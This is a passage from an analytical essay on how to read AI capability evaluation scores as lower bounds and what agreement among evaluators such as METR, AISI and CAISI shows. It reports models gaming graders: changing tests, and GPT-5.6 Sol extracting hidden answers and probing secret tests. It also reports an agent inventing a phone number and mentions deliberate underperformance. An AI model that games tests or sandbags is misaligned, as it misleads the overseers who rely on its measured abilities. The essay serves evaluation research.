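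Gringras and Salahshoor had expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best available. They found no such difference.

Small losses can combine into a large one. If nine features of a test each lower a model's score by 5% and their effects are independent, the model gets 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the score it would otherwise get. If each lowers the score by 10%, it gets 39%. In practice the effects interact. For example, a good scaffold may make up for a poor prompt.

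In their worked example on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the score falls from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. Several of these steps also change the model. The step for a weaker scaffold, for instance, moves from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other steps are estimates from comparisons on different systems. The example therefore does not measure how much poor elicitation lowers any one model's score.

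### Which causes evaluators share

Some obstacles affect every outside evaluator, and others come from one team's choices. If evaluator j has a total shortfall of uⱼ, we can write

uⱼ = c + vⱼ,

where c is the shared shortfall, the part that is the same for everyone, and vⱼ is the evaluator's own shortfall. The table sorts the causes by where they usually belong.

| Cause | Usually | When it may differ |
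|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt or scaffold | Own | Several teams use the same public scaffold |
| Broken tools | Own | The fault is in a benchmark that everyone uses |
| Refusals from built-in safeguards | Shared | One team gets a version without safeguards, or uses wording that provokes more refusals |
| No fine-tuning | Shared for closed models | The developer lets one team fine-tune |
| Short testing window | Shared before release | One team gets the model earlier or has more staff |
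| No reasoning text | Shared | The developer shows it to selected evaluators |
| Deliberate underperformance | Shared | One team has access or methods that overcome it |

Suppose a model's highest possible score is 80%, and three teams each lose 12 points because they cannot fine-tune it. If their own mistakes cost them another 2, 5 and 9 points, they report 66%, 63% and 59%. A fourth team that also cannot fine-tune the model, but has a perfect prompt and scaffold, would reach 68%. Readers could not tell from how close these scores are that all four teams lost the same 12 points.

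Whether all evaluators share a cause of low scores can depend on who the evaluators are. Outsiders who use the ordinary product all lack fine-tuning, so they share that loss. If the developer's own team also reports a score, it may have fine-tuned the model, in which case only some of the evaluators have the loss. Evaluators can help readers separate shared losses from individual ones by stating what access they had and what they did with it.

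### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much access can vary among outsiders. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and did not set out to measure the most a model could do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

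Anthropic offered METR measurements from model training, the compute used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's list as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ordinary testing of a public model provides none of this. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore could not find out whether better elicitation would have raised their scores.

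With the internal scores included, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times, and Mowshowitz points out that an earlier figure, without the latest internal models, was about 1.7. The public models' scores alone could fit one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but Mowshowitz thinks the internal results rule that out.

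Shortfalls complicate this kind of estimate, because subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on the true difference. Suppose an old model scores 45% but could reach 60%, and a new one scores 65% but could reach 70%. The measured gain is 20 points, but the true gain is 10. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR considered whether Anthropic's earlier figures had been too low. If so, part of the apparent acceleration came from a shrinking shortfall.

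METR could also compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa writes that the public version put the acceleration of research below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

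Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

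METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot repeat the analysis. Another evaluator might have read the redacted evidence differently, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR is getting closer access somewhat more often. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, office space and use of internal tools, but kept the power to require redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

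## When a score is not a valid lower bound

Small budgets, weak scaffolds and limited access all lower a score, so the score can serve as a lower bound on the model's capability. Other errors inflate the score, and although an inflated score may still be below the model's maximum capability, readers can no longer assume that it is.

A reported score is a valid floor when these conditions hold:

- The evaluator has allowed for luck.
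- Nobody picked the result from several because it was the highest.
- The model worked out its answers instead of remembering them or looking them up.
- The grader passed only genuine solutions.
- The class of methods, E, includes any help that people gave the model.

A time horizon also requires the right task lengths.

### Luck and selection

If a model attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 66, its expected score could still be below 66% because the runs may have gone unusually well. A standard calculation gives a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit of about 58%, which is the figure to use as the floor. This limit is slightly cautious for a fixed set of tasks, since tasks that the model always solves or always fails add no random variation to the score. An evaluator who wants to generalise to similar tasks must also allow for random variation in which tasks the suite contains.

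METR's intervals do this, which is one reason they are so wide. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Ordinary lower confidence limits are not valid if the evaluator runs several versions of a test and reports the best result. Suppose five prompts are equally good, with an expected score of 60%, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the five results is on average 1.163 standard deviations too high, so the evaluator would report about 63.5%. With twenty prompts, the average excess would be 5.6 points. A 95% lower limit for a single prompt is above the expected score 5% of the time, but the highest of five such limits is above it 23% of the time.

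Looking for the best prompt is still good elicitation if the evaluator then tests that prompt on separate tasks, as AISI's protocol recommends. METR uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then runs the resulting set-up six times on each task in a larger test set.

An evaluator who used every task to choose a prompt can rerun the highest-scoring prompt on the same tasks and report only the new runs. That gives a fair lower bound for those tasks, but the prompt may suit them better than it suits other tasks of the same kind. Selection bias also arises when a reader takes the highest of several evaluators' lower bounds.

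### Leaked answers

Test questions often leak into training data, directly or in close paraphrase (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*). According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that leaks and badly designed tests limited the value of SWE-bench Verified for measuring the leading models.

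A model that has memorised an answer can produce it, so its score is still accurate for the test, but the score is no longer sound evidence about new tasks of the same kind. If 20 of 100 tasks have leaked, and a model solves all of them and 46 of the other 80, it scores 66% overall but only 57.5% on the clean tasks. An evaluator who knows which tasks leaked can report the score on the clean tasks.

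Agents with internet access can also find answers during a test. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and in several runs the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs, then checked the other runs on the same tasks by hand and excluded a few more cases.

In the March 2026 analysis that compared different curves, METR's Barry also checked whether public tasks were inflating time horizons. Of the 228 tasks in the suite, 34 had public instructions and solutions. Removing those tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

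Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on one task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed, and in every run on another where Opus 4.5 had succeeded 25% of the time.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems such as the RE-Bench tasks. Barry therefore suspected that the drop showed how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. That is plausible, and 7 hours 11 minutes is still above 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's published interval. But METR calculated that interval with the public tasks included, and one based only on private tasks would probably start lower.

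Scores are also easier to inflate when a suite has few tasks at the relevant lengths. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours, the range that contained the leading models' horizons in 2025. A developer who happened to train a model on similar tasks could have lengthened its horizon considerably without making the model much better at other work.

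### Runs that exploit the grader

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. The US standards agency NIST warns that agents that can write and run code have many opportunities to find unintended solutions. It cites cases where METR saw models change the tests or the scoring code.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

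| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly, so the honest result is missing, like the lost results in Manski's approach. Counting these runs as failures gives the lowest possible success rate. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures the ability to pass by any means, which is not the ability METR wanted to test.

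The first row is therefore the best starting point for a lower bound, with a lower limit of 5 hours. That limit is still less secure than a simple success rate, because extra failures on short tasks can lengthen a strong model's fitted 50% horizon. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

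METR finds such runs by using language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious transcripts, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. Cheating that isn't flagged still counts as success. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so an evaluator could state the rules more clearly and rerun the task, which might produce an honest attempt to score.

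### Grading errors

Graders sometimes mistakenly reject correct solutions and sometimes mistakenly accept wrong ones. OpenAI notes that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Such tests may reject correct solutions that take a different approach. This lowers the score, which remains a valid lower bound but a less informative one.

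One of the main researchers behind METR's time horizon work gives an extreme example. If 2% of tasks were broken, every model would fail them, and the estimated task length at which each model succeeds 99% of the time would be zero.

A grader that accepts wrong answers can make the floor invalid. Let p be the share of tasks the model really solves, s its expected score and α the chance that the grader passes a wrong answer. Then s is at most p + (1 − p)α, which gives

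p ≥ (s − α)/(1 − α).

With a score of 66% and α of 5%, the model actually solves at least 64% of the tasks. But suppose the model gets ten attempts at each task and needs only one pass. If the grader's errors are independent, a task on which all ten answers are wrong still has a 40% chance of counting as solved, so the same score implies only that the model actually solves at least 43% of the tasks. Repeated attempts are a legitimate way to elicit a model's ability, but they require a much more accurate grader.

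### Human help

Kapoor and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations, in which an agent works on one or a few long, realistic tasks, people may help it, and researchers study its records closely. In one, they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes. Apple's decision arrived ten days later, and the app is now in the store.

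People stepped in five times. Apple's rules or the researchers' safeguards required some of these interventions, and a software crash caused another. Only one reflected a weakness in the agent, which could not find login details the researchers had already provided.

The result is a lower bound on what the agent can do for a user willing to give the same help. It does not show that the agent could have published the app alone. If E contains only methods without human help, this run lies outside E. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend recording when, why and how people intervene. They acknowledge that even classifying the crash as an infrastructure problem rather than an agent failure was a judgement call.

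The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form. A grader that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed this.

Kapoor and colleagues say they aim to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve, but a success only raises the lower bound. They also warn that one success under favourable conditions is little evidence of how reliable an agent is. If an agent succeeds once in fifty attempts, the lower bound applies to users who can run about fifty attempts and recognise the one that worked.

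### Errors in task lengths

A time horizon can be too long even if the evaluator grades every run correctly, because the task lengths may be wrong. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks that really take 2, 4 and 8 hours. In each group, the evaluator labels a third of the tasks correctly, a third at half their true length and a third at double. The tasks labelled 4 hours are then an even mixture of the three groups, so the errors balance. But every task labelled 16 hours really takes 8, so a model that can do all 8-hour tasks and nothing longer would pass every task labelled 16 hours.

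The same thing happens near the upper end of any suite whose task lengths are uncertain. The evaluator is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks labeled as longest, and the suite has no even longer tasks with underestimated lengths to offset these errors. This substantially raises the scores only of models strong enough to solve the longest tasks.

METR's task-length labels contain a lot of error. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. Where METR relies on an estimate instead of a timed attempt, 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

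In one of two attempts to measure the effect, Barry relabeled every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

The other method, SIMEX, adds random error to the labels, measures how much the horizon grows, and extends the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. If doubling the variance of the error multiplies the horizon by some factor, the corrected horizon is the original divided by that factor. For Opus 4.6, this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original estimate. But the added error increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%, so Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

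Using only private tasks and applying the SIMEX correction reduced the horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. This is almost exactly the lower end of METR's published interval, which accounts for neither change. If both corrections are right, that lower end is close to a best estimate and makes no allowance for chance variation.

A different error makes horizons too short. METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, which are right-censored because someone who gives up after 10 hours would have needed longer to finish. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The two errors work in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether the published horizon for Opus 4.6 is too long or too short overall.

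### Do benchmarks overstate practical ability?

Many researchers think benchmark scores make models look more useful than they are, which seems to contradict the idea that scores are lower bounds. Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores can be either too low or too high. Small budgets and incidental obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA that blocks an agent, make scores too low. But if a task is precise enough for a benchmark, developers can also train models to do well on that kind of task, so scores can overstate how useful models are for real work, which is usually less clearly defined.

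METR compared automatic scoring with human judgement in the 2025 experiment with 18 software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project's own tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions in full and found none ready to use. Even the four that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

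Four solutions are too few to show how often a passing solution is usable. The larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four software maintainers review 296 code changes written by five AI models, along with human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers did not know which changes were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this strictness. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

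These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write more acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The acceptance rate is itself a lower bound on what the models could achieve by the maintainers' standard.

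The contradiction disappears once we separate passing the tests from producing work that maintainers accept. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and could pass on 80% with ideal elicitation. Maintainers accept its work on 30% of tasks, and ideal elicitation would raise that to 45%. The 60% is a valid lower bound on how often the model can pass the tests, but it overstates how often the model can produce acceptable work, even with ideal elicitation. If ideal elicitation could instead raise acceptance to 70%, the 60% would overstate the current acceptance rate but understate the achievable one.

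The same score can be a lower bound on one quantity and an upper bound on another. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and a small check found an exception in only one of 27 issues. On that assumption, the raw acceptance rate for a set of changes cannot exceed the share that passes the tests. A 60% test score is then a lower bound on what the model could score with better elicitation, and an upper bound on the share of that particular set of changes that maintainers would accept.

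METR (2026) distinguished test performance from practical ability when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

For dangerous abilities, test scores may overstate real performance by less, or even understate it. An attacker needs only an exploit that works, not the readable, well-documented code a maintainer wants. Real networks may have defenders that a practice network lacks, which would make the test score too high. But attackers may also choose the weakest of many targets, which could make their success rate higher than the score.

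## What agreement among several evaluators shows

Several evaluators can test the same model, get nearly the same score, and all fall short of the most the model can do, because valid capability scores err only downwards and evaluators often face the same obstacles. Their agreement would suggest that the score is close to the model's maximum if each evaluator's error had its own cause and was as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

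### Combining several floors

Suppose n evaluators test one version of a model on the same tasks. Let c be the model's ceiling, s the shared shortfall and uᵢ the own shortfall of evaluator i. (The section on elicitation used c for the shared part.) Ignoring noise, evaluator i's score is

yᵢ = c − s − uᵢ, with s ≥ 0 and uᵢ ≥ 0.

The ceiling here covers every method that any of the evaluators used, and a budget at least as large as the biggest of theirs. Neither shortfall can be negative, so c is at least as high as each score, and therefore

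c ≥ max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ).

When several evaluators test the same model, their joint lower bound on its capability is the highest score, not the average. If one evaluator gets 62% and another, whose tools kept crashing, gets 40%, the lower bound is 62%. The average, 51%, is also a lower bound, but a weaker one. Averaging makes sense when errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but failures like crashing tools only lower scores.

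Real scores also contain noise, and the highest of several probably benefited from luck, so an analyst should use lower confidence limits adjusted for the number of scores. Inflation is a bigger danger here than in an average, because the highest score alone sets the joint floor. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so readers should check whether the evaluator with the highest score checked for cheating.

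Results for individual tasks can raise the joint lower bound further. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks with one team's scaffold and 62 with another's. Across both scaffolds, it could have solved anywhere from 62 tasks, if all 60 are among the 62, to all 100, if the two sets overlap as little as possible. A user who ran both scaffolds and could recognise a correct answer would get the combined total, at the combined cost. The two overall scores do not show where in that range the total lies, so evaluators would have to publish which tasks the model solved with each scaffold.

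### What the scores leave open

The scores depend on c and s only through the difference c − s. Adding 10 points to both leaves every score as it was, so the data do not identify the ceiling, however many evaluators take part. Subtracting one score from another removes c and s altogether:

yᵢ − yⱼ = uⱼ − uᵢ.

Close agreement therefore shows that the evaluators' own shortfalls are similar in size, but not that they are small, and it puts no limit on s.

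Take five scores of 60, 60, 61, 61 and 62. The joint floor is 62. To estimate the ceiling, an analyst might assume that there is no shared shortfall and that the own shortfalls are independent and uniform, meaning that each is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some unknown maximum. The scores then fall at random in an interval whose top end is the ceiling. Five scores divide that interval into six gaps, which are equal on average. Four of the gaps lie between the lowest score and the highest, and one lies between the highest score and the ceiling. The size of that last gap is therefore about a quarter of the range, which gives the estimate

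max + range/(n − 1) = 62 + 2/4 = 62.5.

Under the same assumptions, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 64.2. If the ceiling were 90, the last gap would be 14 times the range of the scores. The chance of a gap at least that large is about 1 in 50,000, so the analyst would be almost certain that the ceiling was not 90.

Now suppose that the shared shortfall, s, is 28 because none of the five could fine-tune the model. A ceiling of 90 with own shortfalls of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 reproduces the five scores exactly. With the same own shortfalls, so does any other ceiling from 62 to 100 if s equals the ceiling minus 62. For example, a ceiling of 75 fits if s is 13. The near-certainty came entirely from assuming that s was zero.

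More evaluators would make this worse, because the analyst would measure c − s more precisely without learning anything about c. With 50 scores in the same two-point range, the estimate would fall to 62.04 and its confidence limit would tighten.

If the five scores had been 40, 45, 50, 58 and 62, the joint floor would still be 62, but the same formula would put the ceiling at 67.5. Whether the evaluators agree affects only the estimate of how much higher the ceiling might be, which, unlike the lower bound, depends on s.

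The estimate can be unsound even when evaluators' faults are independent. Suppose a test set-up can have 100 small faults, each of which lowers the score by half a point, and each evaluator independently has an even chance of making each one. Each evaluator would lose about 25 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Five evaluators would typically score within about 6 points of one another, but none would have a realistic chance of coming within 10 points of the ceiling. Most of the loss therefore behaves like a shared shortfall, even though the faults have no common cause. This problem doesn't show up under the uniform assumption, which implies that every evaluator has a fair chance of near-perfect elicitation.

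### How far agreement should move a reader

The same example works with probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the ceiling is low, near 62, or high, near 90. Five evaluators then report scores within two points of each other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ceiling is low becomes

P(agreement | low) / [P(agreement | low) + P(agreement | high)].

The table uses invented probabilities for two kinds of evaluators.

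| Evaluators' methods | Chance of close agreement if the ceiling is low | Chance of close agreement if it is high | Probability that the ceiling is low, after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limits on access and budget | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.01 | 99% |

Evaluators who share the same limits would probably have agreed even if the ceiling were high, so their agreement barely changes the reader's estimate from 50%. Independent methods would usually have produced scattered scores if the ceiling were high. A probability of 0.01 for close agreement in that case is not extreme. If each evaluator's own shortfall were uniformly distributed between 0 and 40 points, three evaluators would score within two points of each other about 0.7% of the time, and five about 0.003%.

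Readers seldom know which row applies. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that the methods are independent. The chance of agreement under a high ceiling is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.09, and the probability of a low ceiling after agreement is 91%. Adding evaluators could raise this only to about 92%, even if it reduced the 0.01 to zero, because there would still be a 10% chance that the evaluators all have the same limits. To become more confident, the reader would need to learn more about the methods.

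Agreement among evaluators is strong evidence that the ceiling is near their scores when they would have been unlikely to agree if it were much higher. Their methods have to differ in the things most likely to hold the score down, and each method needs a real chance of getting close to the ceiling. Suppose the developer's own team fine-tunes the model, a government institute allows twenty times the usual number of tokens, and a security company builds a specialised scaffold. If all three get about 62%, the ceiling could still be 90%, but only if none of these advantages made much difference. With a ceiling that high, three outside teams using the ordinary product would be much more likely to agree on 62%.

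The tasks also need to leave room for a higher score. If every evaluator reports 100% on a test, their agreement doesn't show how the model would do on harder tasks. And the evaluators should finish before they see each other's results. A team that knows the others got 61% will probably keep looking for faults if its own score is 45% and stop looking if it is 60%. The scores would then agree partly because the teams used each other's results to decide when to stop.

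This kind of independence differs from the kind people usually discuss. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and that questions remain about the field's independence. An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer is freer to publish an unwelcome result. But two such evaluators can still lose the same points for the same reason if the developer gives both the same restricted access. Two teams inside one company could share fewer reasons for losing points if only one fine-tuned the model.

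### Why counting fewer evaluators does not fix the problem

Statisticians have a standard correction for measurements that are not independent. If n measurements have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This is the variance that a smaller number of independent measurements would have, called the effective sample size:

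n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones. Adding more evaluators cannot raise this effective number, n_eff, above 2, because n_eff approaches 1/ρ as the number of evaluators grows.

Correcting for correlated errors makes the margin of error more accurate but doesn't change the average. The five scores average 60.8. If the standard deviation of the errors is 1 point, the 95% margin around the average is 0.9 points for independent errors and 1.5 points for errors with a correlation of 0.5. If the ceiling is 90, the average is 29.2 points too low in both cases.

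The correlation may not reveal the problem, because it measures whether errors vary together. If every evaluator loses exactly 28 points on every model and their other errors are unrelated, ρ is zero. The formula then counts all five evaluators in full, even though each score is at least 28 points too low. Nor can ρ be estimated from one set of scores for one model. An analyst would need scores for many models and an independent measure of each model's ceiling to compare them with.

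### Agreeing measurements that were wrong

Physicists have sometimes discovered that agreeing measurements shared an error, because they often learn a constant's value much more accurately years later. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) compared past measurements and recommended values of constants, such as the speed of light, with later, better ones. The reported uncertainties were consistently too small for the actual errors.

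In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. Several measurements from the preceding years were close to that figure. The speed is now fixed at 299,792.458, which exceeds Birge's value by about four times his stated uncertainty.

The comparison between physics and AI evaluation is loose. Errors in physics can make a result too high or too low, so physicists had more reason to average their results than evaluators do. Physicists could also design their own apparatus, while outside evaluators of a closed model depend on the access its developer grants. Both differences suggest that agreement should count for less in capability testing than in physics. But the physics record cannot show how often AI evaluators share a shortfall or how large it usually is.

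In May 2026, AISI observed that its doubling time for hacking time horizons, 4.7 months, was close to the 4.2 months that METR's results implied for software. The two organisations used different tasks and a slightly different selection of models. Their agreement did not reveal that AISI's usual token budget had been flattening its trend, which AISI found when it later raised the budget.

### Published tests of GPT-5.5

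OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is a good candidate for a real comparison because three outside organisations tested its hacking ability at about the same time. They were the security company Irregular, AISI, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. OpenAI summarised their results in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with a release. CAISI (2026) also reported a score for GPT-5.5 in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

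| Evaluator | Access | Tokens per attempt | Scaffold | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Single-skill challenges in three areas | Average success of 98%, 92% and 54% |
| Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 11 long attack scenarios | 7 solved; average success 26% |
| CAISI, before release | Launch version and one with fewer refusals | Not stated | Not stated | Capture-the-flag tasks, finding vulnerabilities, probing by experts | Better than earlier GPT models; no scores given |
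| CAISI, May 2026 | Not stated | 1 million (weighted) | Standard agent from the Inspect toolkit | 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks | 71% |
| AISI | Launch version and one with fewer refusals | 50 million | Described only as simple | Expert-level hacking tasks | 66.7% with one attempt, 90.5% with five |
| AISI | Launch version and one with fewer refusals | 100 million | Not stated | The Last Ones, a simulated company network | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts |

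These results are not comparable because no two rows use the same tasks and the known token limits differ by a factor of up to 100, without accounting for CAISI's weighting of tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes its task suites but not its budget or scaffold. A joint floor requires scores on a common set of tasks, so the highest figure in the table, 98%, cannot be used as one.

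The apparent agreement between CAISI's 71% and AISI's 66.7% for GPT-5.5 on hard hacking tasks depends on how hard each government institute's tasks are. CAISI's tasks come from a platform that Arizona State University developed, and AISI's come from its own suite. If AISI had included more easy tasks in its expert set, its score would have been higher and the apparent agreement would have disappeared, even though the model was the same.

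The evaluators agree about the order of the models. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. In AISI's tests, the success rate with five attempts rose from 71.4% to 90.5%. These percentages and their margins of error match 15 and 19 successes on 21 tasks, so the improvement is four tasks. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on two sets of tasks, though its experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tried the model themselves.

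This agreement is evidence that GPT-5.5 was better at hacking than its predecessors, because the tasks were different and anything that lowers both models' scores equally cancels out in a comparison. It does not establish an upper limit on GPT-5.5's ability, and AISI observed that performance was still rising at both of its token limits.

The evaluators may also have used similar methods. None of the descriptions mentions fine-tuning. CAISI ran its May tests with an agent built into Inspect, a testing toolkit that AISI released in 2024. If both institutes used the same agent, any weakness in it would contribute to the shortfall in both their scores.

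Reports on other fields have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' reports on chemistry and biology tests against STREAM, a framework with 23 criteria for what such reports should disclose. At least one report met 16 of the criteria in part or in full, so companies can evidently publish most of this information. But descriptions of individual tests usually met far fewer. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

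### Two institutes, one measurement

Evaluators can also produce a single result together, as AISI and CAISI did in July 2026 when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the model reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. On a public test of writing software exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target. The leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

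Two institutes are credited with these figures, but the figures come from one set of tests, so n is 1 in the notation above. Having two teams check the work makes mistakes in running the tests or interpreting the results less likely. It doesn't remove limits in the testing itself, such as the token budget or the way Moonshot hosted the model, which led the institutes to run only some of their tests.

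Newer models do not always have more results to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one outside evaluator for the model's hacking capabilities, Irregular, and one for its biology capabilities, the non-profit SecureBio. Irregular found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* again gives neither a token budget nor a scaffold. AISI tested the same model on the Zero Energy network, but used different tasks, so its result cannot confirm or contradict Irregular's score.

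The one quantity that two groups have both estimated for Astra is its time horizon when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It describes this as in line with AISI's estimate of 30 minutes, which came from mathematics tasks alone.

The agreement is weak evidence for two reasons. The top of the wider range is 7.5 times the bottom, so AISI's figure could have been quite different and still fallen inside it. The test suite is also close to saturation for this model, which makes long horizons hard to rule out. Both estimates do suggest rapid progress. The group behind the wider suite had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

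### Errors that agreement does rule out

Agreement among evaluators is evidence against mistakes particular to one of them. In the five-score example, no team's shortfall exceeds another's by more than 2 points. If one team's tools had crashed on a quarter of the tasks, its score would almost certainly have stood out. When five teams get nearly the same result, it is unlikely that one of them misread the instructions or used a faulty copy of the model.

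CAISI used this when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. It ran the model on its own rented hardware, where a wrong setting could have lowered every score. To check for such faults, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The match made a serious fault in CAISI's set-up unlikely, at least for tasks of that kind, but it was not evidence that either organisation had got the best possible performance from the model.

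The protection against separate mistakes comes mainly from having many evaluators. Suppose each team independently has a 20% chance of making a mistake that lowers its score by more than 10 points. The chance that all five do so is about 0.03%. Only one team has to do well for the joint floor to hold, so the floor would be nearly as safe if the other four had made mistakes and scored much lower. Agreement adds some assurance about each individual score, which matters to someone who wants to use one of those teams' results on another model.

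### What disagreement teaches

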